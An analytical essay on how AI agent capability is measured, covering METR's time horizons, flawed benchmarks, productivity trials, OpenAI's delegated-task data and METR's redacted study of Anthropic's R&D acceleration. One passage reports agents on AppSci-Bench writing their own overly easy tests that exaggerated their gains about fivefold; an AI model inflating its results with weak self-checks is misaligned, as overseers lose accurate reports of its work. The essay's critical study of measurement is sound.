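AI developers train their models on large numbers of tasks where a program can check the answer and reward success. Any task that a benchmark can grade automatically could also be a training task. METR therefore argues that a benchmark avoids overestimating real performance only if it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

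The scripts can also be wrong. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of real software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether the agent's change is correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of them flawed, and five software developers judged 249 flawed. In one task, the description specified a single space but the test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions. The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count of flawed tasks, only 72.6% were sound, so the best model must have passed some of the flawed ones.

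### Messiness within METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of benchmark tasks matters. They listed 16 properties that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every property it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

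Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, success had improved about as fast in both. This is the best evidence that tidy tasks make time horizons look longer without making them appear to grow faster. However, it only covers messiness scores up to 8, and even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy.

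### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new runs. METR fitted the usual curve to benchmarks that broke their results down by difficulty. For those with only an overall score, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own suite (a *b* of about 0.6) and found the horizon that would produce that score.

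| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | different method, based on driving data | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

METR's software results were typical of intellectual tasks with checkable answers, and no domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But the length of task that agents could complete varied widely between domains. An agent that could handle 100-minute software tasks half the time might manage only two-minute tasks when operating a desktop.

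The computer-use figures are rough. For OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, METR divided the length of recorded human demonstrations by the human success rate of 72.36%. The benchmark's designers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the gap may come from poor tools and visual perception rather than the difficulty of the work. That wouldn't explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying text. This gap has since shrunk, as the best web agents of 2026 are about level with WebArena's human baseline.

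The time-horizon scale did not work for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure would be a poor measure of ability because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

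With gaps this large, the mix of tasks largely determines an overall score. For example, an agent with a *b* of 0.6 and horizons of 100 minutes on software and two minutes on computer use would succeed on 74% of 30-minute software tasks and 9% of 30-minute computer-use tasks. Its average success rate would be 67% on a job made up of nine-tenths software tasks and one-tenth computer-use tasks, and 15% with those shares reversed.

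METR notes that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but doesn't know whether the difference is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. With a constant factor, agents reach each level of real work some time after they reach it on benchmarks, but if the rates differ, that delay keeps growing.

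### Two samples of paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, draws its tasks from economically important occupations rather than from work that a script can grade. OpenAI picked nine large sectors of the US economy and 44 mostly digital occupations within them that account for a lot of wages. It therefore stated the population of occupations and the rule for selecting them, but did not do the same for the tasks within each occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped to design the tasks, which include writing a report to a police chief about buying new duty rifles. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and the model's work is rated better, as good or worse.

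*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which came out a month later, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos and small games. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

The two benchmarks produced very different results in autumn 2025. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model on GDPval, at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, completed 2.5% of the projects. OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for its GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but the autumn figures are better to compare because they are only a month apart, which left little time for progress.

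| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals design them for the test | Projects that freelancers had completed |
| Typical product | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Designs, drawings, video, games |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which of the two is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Score of a typical professional | About 50%, leaving ties aside | 100%, by construction |

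Task length explains only some of the gap. Going from 7 to 29 hours is about two doublings. With a *b* of 0.6, that would lower a success rate of 48% to about 22%, which is still nine times the 2.5% that Manus achieved.

Much of the rest probably comes from the type of product and what the graders were asked. Language models write reports far more easily than they produce a consistent set of architectural drawings, which an agent must make with specialised software and check visually. A grader comparing two reports can prefer the one with a minor error if it is better written, but a client who orders five drawings needs all five to be right. If an agent gets each drawing right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all five right about 33% of the time.

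GDPval also supplies the context that a worker normally has to find. Transformer notes that models did well when given the brief, the data and the format, and less well in occupations that depend on building connections over time or working out what a client really wants. The Remote Labor Index doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out projects that need live contact with the client. Freelance projects also involve far more animation and far less administration than most office work. GDPval is better evidence about well-specified documents and the Remote Labor Index about complete multimedia projects, but neither score estimates the share of all remote work that agents could do.

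### Patches that maintainers would merge

In software, researchers can compare an automatic grade with the judgement of the people who would use the result. In SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, an agent receives a reported problem in an open-source program and writes a patch, which passes if the project's tests pass. For its March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would any contribution. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.

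The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness. They also reviewed the human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing their origin, and approved only 68% of them. If they approve 34% of a model's passing patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Without this adjustment, disagreements between reviewers would count against the agents.

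However, the agents had no chance to revise, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstate how many patches are ready to use, but weak evidence about how many an agent could get accepted after a round of comments.

### Trials with working developers

An AI-written patch that is good enough to merge may still not save developers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers working on projects they had known for years. The developers listed 246 tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time,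 and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

At the time, METR's chart gave the best models horizons of about an hour or more. The two results are compatible because the chart covers agents working alone on unfamiliar, self-contained tasks, while the trial covers experts who have to write the request, wait, check the answer and often repair it. METR adds that doubling a horizon does not double the amount of work one can automate, because an agent that needs half as many interventions probably fails in more complicated ways, and each intervention takes longer.

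METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result rules out zero effect. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

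Benchmarks suffer from similar sampling failures, but this one runs in the opposite direction because the missing tasks were those best suited to AI. METR now says an accurate experiment on researchers' productivity is very difficult to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one alternative. This avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but it loses the random assignment that made the first trial convincing.

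### OpenAI's records of delegated work

An AI company can observe which real tasks its staff hand to agents and how they turn out. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported the following estimates for its own researchers' requests, counting only tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
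| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 1 August to 18 October as the period for the highest and lowest rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds three broader categories, and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two narrower ones.

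| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

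Unlike most benchmarks, these figures draw on a real population of tasks, but researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of work, an easier kind with a fixed success rate of 79% and a harder kind with a fixed rate of 25%. If the easier kind grew from 10% to 40% of requests, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

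The bias could equally run the other way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post with the same main title, found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the requests within a time band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

According to the September post, an AI agent judges whether each session succeeded, and the human time is also an estimate. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and the effect of this depends on how many there were. If 30 sessions in 100 were uncertain and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, the success rate for all 100 could be anything from 32% to 62%. The post also reports that in the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate depends considerably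 on whether "success" includes such help.

According to The Rundown AI, Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. This figure comes from an internal index that weights tasks by human working time, and "leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. OpenAI's 46% is instead a share of delegated tasks of one length. An agent could succeed at 46% of what people delegate and still do a tiny share of all the work if people delegate little, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents are ahead.

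### A gap of 33 times

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the sharpest criticism of benchmark-based horizons, compares these internal data with the 80% time horizon that METR's chart would imply for the newest models. METR had not measured those models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In the internal data, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

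Multiplying back gives benchmark-based figures of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models (33 × 16 minutes) and a little over six for Google's (41 × 9 minutes). Both figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The newer models are surely better than Mythos Preview, but the 33-fold gap depends partly on a rule of thumb, and an error in that rule would have nothing to do with the difference between tests and real work.

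METR timed people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI used estimates of how long people would take. If OpenAI's estimates were half the true times, the real gap would be half as large.

Whose time is measured probably matters more. METR's times are for skilled newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam is right that the 33-fold gap is larger than that, but on METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, converting them to newcomers' times at that ratio would shrink the gap to a factor of 2 to 7. The size of this correction is a guess, because OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take.

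Vague or impossible requests lower real-world success in a way that a cleaned-up benchmark doesn't. Naam allowed for this, along with faulty tools, and his 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's reported figure as a result. The allowance is delicate because an 80% horizon is so sensitive to it. Take the agent from the earlier example with a one-hour horizon, for which each doubling of task length halves the odds of success:

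| Share of requests nobody could fulfil | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | under 4 minutes |
| 20% | 36 minutes | zero |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. The 50% horizon changes little by comparison.

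That suggests looking at OpenAI's data at 50% too. A curve of METR's type through the two published time bands, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these rough values:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck, since this calculation makes no allowance for bad requests. Two points per month are also too few to fit a curve reliably, and three of the four horizons lie outside the bands. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of nine hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times as long as 2 hours 15 minutes. The gap is smaller than the 33-fold one but still very large, and a specialist's advantage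 over a newcomer could explain most of it.

The table matters more for Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal horizon has lengthened much more slowly than forecasts assumed. He bases this on the 80% horizon between June and October. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon also hardly grew between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, and their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Whether real-world progress looks slow or close to the benchmark trend therefore depends on which success rate is used and on how many requests had no chance of success from the start.

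The mix of tasks also affects the comparison. METR's suite has nothing like a researcher's half-explained request about a large private code base, and OpenAI's requests include work, such as inference code, where agents do especially badly. Naam has good grounds for saying that a horizon of many hours should not be read as the length of job one can safely hand over at an AI company. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it combines differences in tasks with differences in whose time is counted and who estimates it. Even if that factor is right and stays constant, it amounts to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months.

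### Work that depends on judgement

None of the measurements so far tests whether an agent can decide what is worth doing. According to OpenAI's September post, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output in the company's logs between January and August 2026. Researchers therefore rarely delegated such planning to agents, possibly because agents could not do it, or out of habit or caution. The Rundown AI reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgement, although one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

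METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that is not graded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

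Evaluation design is a good choice for this purpose because it is METR's own job, so the graders know exactly what they would use. It also shows why such tasks are rare in benchmarks, since an expert has to read every design and graders may disagree about what is useful. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the only standard is how closely a rater agrees with other careful raters.

According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's staff. A few verbal grades also aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

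Whole research projects raise the same problem on a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* treats this weakness as an unresolved bottleneck, but allows that it may not hold back AI progress overall. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. They do show that a script could have marked the engineering as a pass, while judging the research took someone who knew the question.

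## Claims with unnamed tasks or unstated conditions

Kirgis and colleagues could report a clear failure because they named the research questions and the people who judged the answers. Many claims about agents lack such details. One example is the claim that "agents now match humans on arbitrary tasks", made without listing the tasks or describing the test conditions.

Suppose a sceptic gives an agent the ten bookkeeping tasks and it fails the three with missing receipts. Whoever made the claim can reply that they didn't have bookkeeping in mind, that the agent needed a bigger budget or that it would have passed with a better harness. If the agent passes all ten, the sceptic can reply that the tasks were too easy or the accountants careless. Both can dismiss any result because the claim doesn't specify a particular outcome, so nobody can test it, even if it is true in some sense.

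### Three readings of "arbitrary"

A speaker may call a task "arbitrary" because they picked it for no special reason. In this sense, showing that a machine matches humans on an arbitrary task takes only one named task, stated conditions, several trials and a human comparison. The result is almost no evidence that the machine can match humans on other tasks. Pocket calculators, for example, have met this standard for half a century because they match people at long division.

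In the random-draw reading, the claim is about a task drawn at random from a stated population, as when the accounting firm samples jobs from last year's log. The evidence is the success rates of agents and people on the sample. Suppose both succeed about 70% of the time, and one agent and one person attempt each of *n* tasks independently. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their success rates is 1.96 × √(0.42/*n*), which is ±13 points for 100 tasks and ±5 points for 650. Anyone who makes this claim also has to say how close the two rates must be to count as a match, since no sample can show that they are exactly equal.

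In the challenger's-choice reading, the agent has to succeed at any task a challenger proposes. One counterexample refutes this claim, so supporters can only report that challengers tried hard and found no failures. If challengers propose 300 tasks and the agent passes them all, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. But that bound applies only to the kinds of task those challengers thought of, and people from another field, such as nurses, might quickly find a failure. The claim also needs a human standard, because no person can do everything a challenger might propose. One fair rule would admit only tasks that nine in ten members of a stated group can complete.

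A claim that doesn't name its task can mislead when the evidence supports one reading and the audience assumes another. A developer who shows an agent building a working app has evidence that it can do a task the developer chose. A viewer who concludes that the agent could do the viewer's own job has assumed something close to the claim that it can do any task a challenger chooses, which the demonstration hardly supports.

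### How the mix of tasks decides the result

Even the random-draw reading leaves speakers a lot of freedom to choose the mix of tasks if they don't state the population. Suppose an agent solves 90% of type-A tasks, such as correcting a ledger, and 20% of type-B tasks, such as finding out why clients are leaving. People solve 70% of each type. If type A makes up a share *a* of the test, the agent's average is 0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.7*a*. The agent does at least as well as people only if *a* is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

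| Share of type-A tasks | Agent's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% |

The benchmark designer's choice of task mix therefore determines whether the agent scores above or below people. With 80 type-A and 20 type-B tasks, the agent leads by 76% to 70%, but with 60 and 40 it trails by 62% to 70%. Both results are honest, and the agent is the same. The break-even point also depends on the human baseline. If people score 60%, type-A tasks need to make up only 57% of the benchmark for the agent to match them, but if people score 80%, the share rises to 86%.

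The designers can easily fix this by publishing the two success rates and defining the two types. A reader can then work out the average for the mix in their own office. With only the 76% to go on, the agent's success rate there could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

In *AppSci-Bench*, AI agents build other agents for businesses. The builders wrote their own tests to improve their work before submitting it, and *AppSci-Bench* then scored the result on data they had never seen. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent reached a near-perfect score on its own test, which typically had only seven or eight items. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that were examined more closely, the average gain was 16.9 points on the self-written tests and 3.2 points on the unseen data. The two scores usually moved in the same direction, so the self-written tests were of some use, but they were too easy and exaggerated the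 gain about fivefold.

### A rising chart made of true numbers

A developer that runs many benchmarks can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a new model gains two points on the average benchmark, but the gains vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of five points. The developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five with the largest gains. If the gains follow a bell curve, the average gain on those five will be about eight points, four times the overall average. A model that had made no progress would still appear to gain about six points.

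Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the five with the largest gains at each release. Over four releases, the reported gains add up to about 32 points, while the typical benchmark has risen by eight. Choosing one set of five at the end and showing its whole history is less misleading, but still gives about 20 points if the gains at successive releases are independent. In both cases every published number is correct, but the reader doesn't see the other 15 benchmarks.

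Selection can also happen before the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and another case in which companies compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. If ten equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score will typically be about 4.6 points above the average.

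Unless readers know how many benchmarks a developer ran and when it chose which ones to report, they can't tell whether the reported progress is typical or the best of many results. The examples above don't prove that progress is slow, because a developer whose models improved on every benchmark could also publish only a selection.

### The case for keeping tasks private

Evaluators have a good reason not to publish their tasks. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a published task and its answer can end up in the next model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory, so publishing every task for the sake of openness may ruin the test for everyone. METR's trial runs on the NanoGPT speedrun showed that the risk of memorization is real.

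However, this argument only justifies hiding the items and their answers. The evaluator can still publish the population of tasks, the sampling rule, the test conditions, the human results and a few sample tasks. If ten of 500 tasks are released, an agent that has memorised all ten gains at most two percentage points, or nothing if the samples don't count towards the score. *AppSci-Bench* hides its evaluation data from builders but describes all seven tasks, gives the number of test items for each (from 10 for slides to 97 for banking) and states how much of each grade comes from a program. It also gives the limits on its standard harness, including a maximum of three hours per build.

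Developers can use a published sampling rule to write thousands of similar tasks for training, which could be a reason to keep the rule secret. Such training may raise the score, but if the agent has really become better at the stated kind of work, the claim about that population of tasks remains true. Extending the claim to other work risks being wrong, because the agent had no such practice there.

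A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions that are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave such details out of the public report, share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party instead of the developer.

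### METR's redacted study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a study that is a hard test of this arrangement. Anthropic had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys.

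Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. The newsletter thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that the redactions covered the analysis of shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress.

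METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on the redacted evidence, was that a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising.

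The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty in the index give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's team wasn't unanimous either.

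#### What outsiders could check

The public version includes a chart of index scores, which readers soon challenged. Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4, according to Rodriguez's account for the 80,000 Hours podcast. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the scores well. METR also got a speed-up of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

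The choice of reference period matters as much as the choice of models. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year and the earlier period had been unusually slow, the same recent scores would give a ratio of recent to normal pace of 1.45. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the ways it could have overestimated the speed-up.

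Unreleased models also affect the result. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders can see these models' scores on the chart but can't test the models themselves. METR worked from records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, didn't ask to try the models either.

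Even so, Anthropic's scores on gradable tasks probably rose faster after October 2025 than before. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's finding but came away convinced. How much faster the scores rose is much less certain, and the public scores alone would fit a factor of 1.4 about as well as a factor of 2.

#### What they had to take on trust

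The cause of the speed-up is harder to judge from outside. METR guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, gives another explanation in a comment added after METR's report. OpenAI's scores had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore have come from the same change in training methods a year later. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but the evidence that persuaded it that AI had become the main cause by October 2026 is mostly redacted. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defends METR by saying that the index scores were never its main reason. He may be right, but outsiders can't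 assess the redacted evidence.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Each person was thinking of their own work, and nobody recorded which tasks they had in mind or how long those tasks would have taken without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report also criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026).

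Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. The usual compromise of keeping test items private and publishing the conditions doesn't fully address this concern. It is meant to stop test answers from leaking, but the published conditions could still show rivals what makes research faster.

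The argument is weaker for data on results. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on internal research tasks, broken down by length and kind of work, and these rates reveal little about how to train a model. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data of comparable detail and quality. Such data would help a reader judge whether the speed-up on well-specified tasks extends to the rest of Anthropic's work. METR says its index's focus on checkable tasks is another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

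METR's access revealed information the public couldn't have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the policy's definition of this threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted study, and judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that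 catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

An outside evaluator that publicly contradicts its host deserves more trust than a company's own summary, and METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic chose what the public could see, and it was preparing to sell shares at the time. A company in that position may want investors to think its progress is fast and regulators to think it is slow, so readers can't guess whether the redactions might overstate or understate that progress. METR seems right to say that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

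### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 checklist developed with 23 experts, covers how developers report a test. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, also from 2025 and by Zhu and colleagues, mostly covers whether the test works.

| Question | STREAM | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports | Benchmarks for agents in any field |
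| Tasks | State how many there are and show an example with a response | Make sure an agent can pass only if it has the ability in question |
| Grading | Describe the graders or grading program and how well graders agree | Make sure a pass means that the agent did the task |
| Results | Give the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human or other comparison | Report the benchmark's known flaws and their effects |

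STREAM has 28 questions, some of them alternatives. One asks developers what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance, which few would think of unprompted. That question alone would show the weakness of the claim about arbitrary tasks, because its author has no answer. STREAM also asks about notable disagreements over the interpretation, which METR's study disclosed despite the redactions.

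A developer could answer every STREAM question and still have a bad test. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. A report could accurately describe that grading rule, the number of runs and the margin of error, and the score would still be too high. A sound benchmark is also of little use if a developer reports only the best of ten runs, so a reader needs to check both the benchmark and the reporting.

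The patchy evidence on compliance isn't encouraging. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found serious problems in most. They estimate that such faults can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported 40% might really be 20%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* finds that model reports frequently omit basic details of method and differ widely in what they disclose, though it gives no comparable count. Some reports modify a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. For its o3 model, for instance, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed the change would compare scores from two different tests.

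### A claim that someone could test

The opening sentence can become testable if its author gives up the word "arbitrary" and fills in the rest. For the bookkeeping agent, it might read as follows:

> This version of the agent, in this harness, succeeds at least as often as qualified accountants, give or take five points, on 650 jobs drawn at random from those that bookkeepers at ten named firms logged in 2026. The agent gets one attempt and at most $20 per job. The accountants get the same files and the time the log allows, but no AI assistant. Reviewers who don't know who did the work decide whether a client could use it.

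The jobs can stay private if an outside body holds them and the firms publish the sampling rule, a few examples, the accountants' results and separate scores for each kind of job. The claim fails if the agent's measured success rate is more than five points below the accountants'. With success rates around 70%, an agent that is truly as good as the accountants would pass this test about 39 times in 40, and one that is ten points worse would pass about once in 40.

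## Reading the trajectory from 2023 to 2025

The bookkeeping claim is about one agent at one time. A trajectory combines many such measurements, and it shows progress only if they are comparable. The tasks and test conditions have to stay the same, or the evaluator has to know how changing them affects the scores. The test needs some tasks that are too hard for the best systems and some that the weakest can do. The trajectory also has to include enough systems that one odd result can't determine the slope.

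MMLU is a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that progress almost stopped after GPT-4, while METR's time horizon grew about ninetyfold.

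### From 3.5 minutes to 320

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates from its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. These are its 50% horizons for some of the main models of the period:

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
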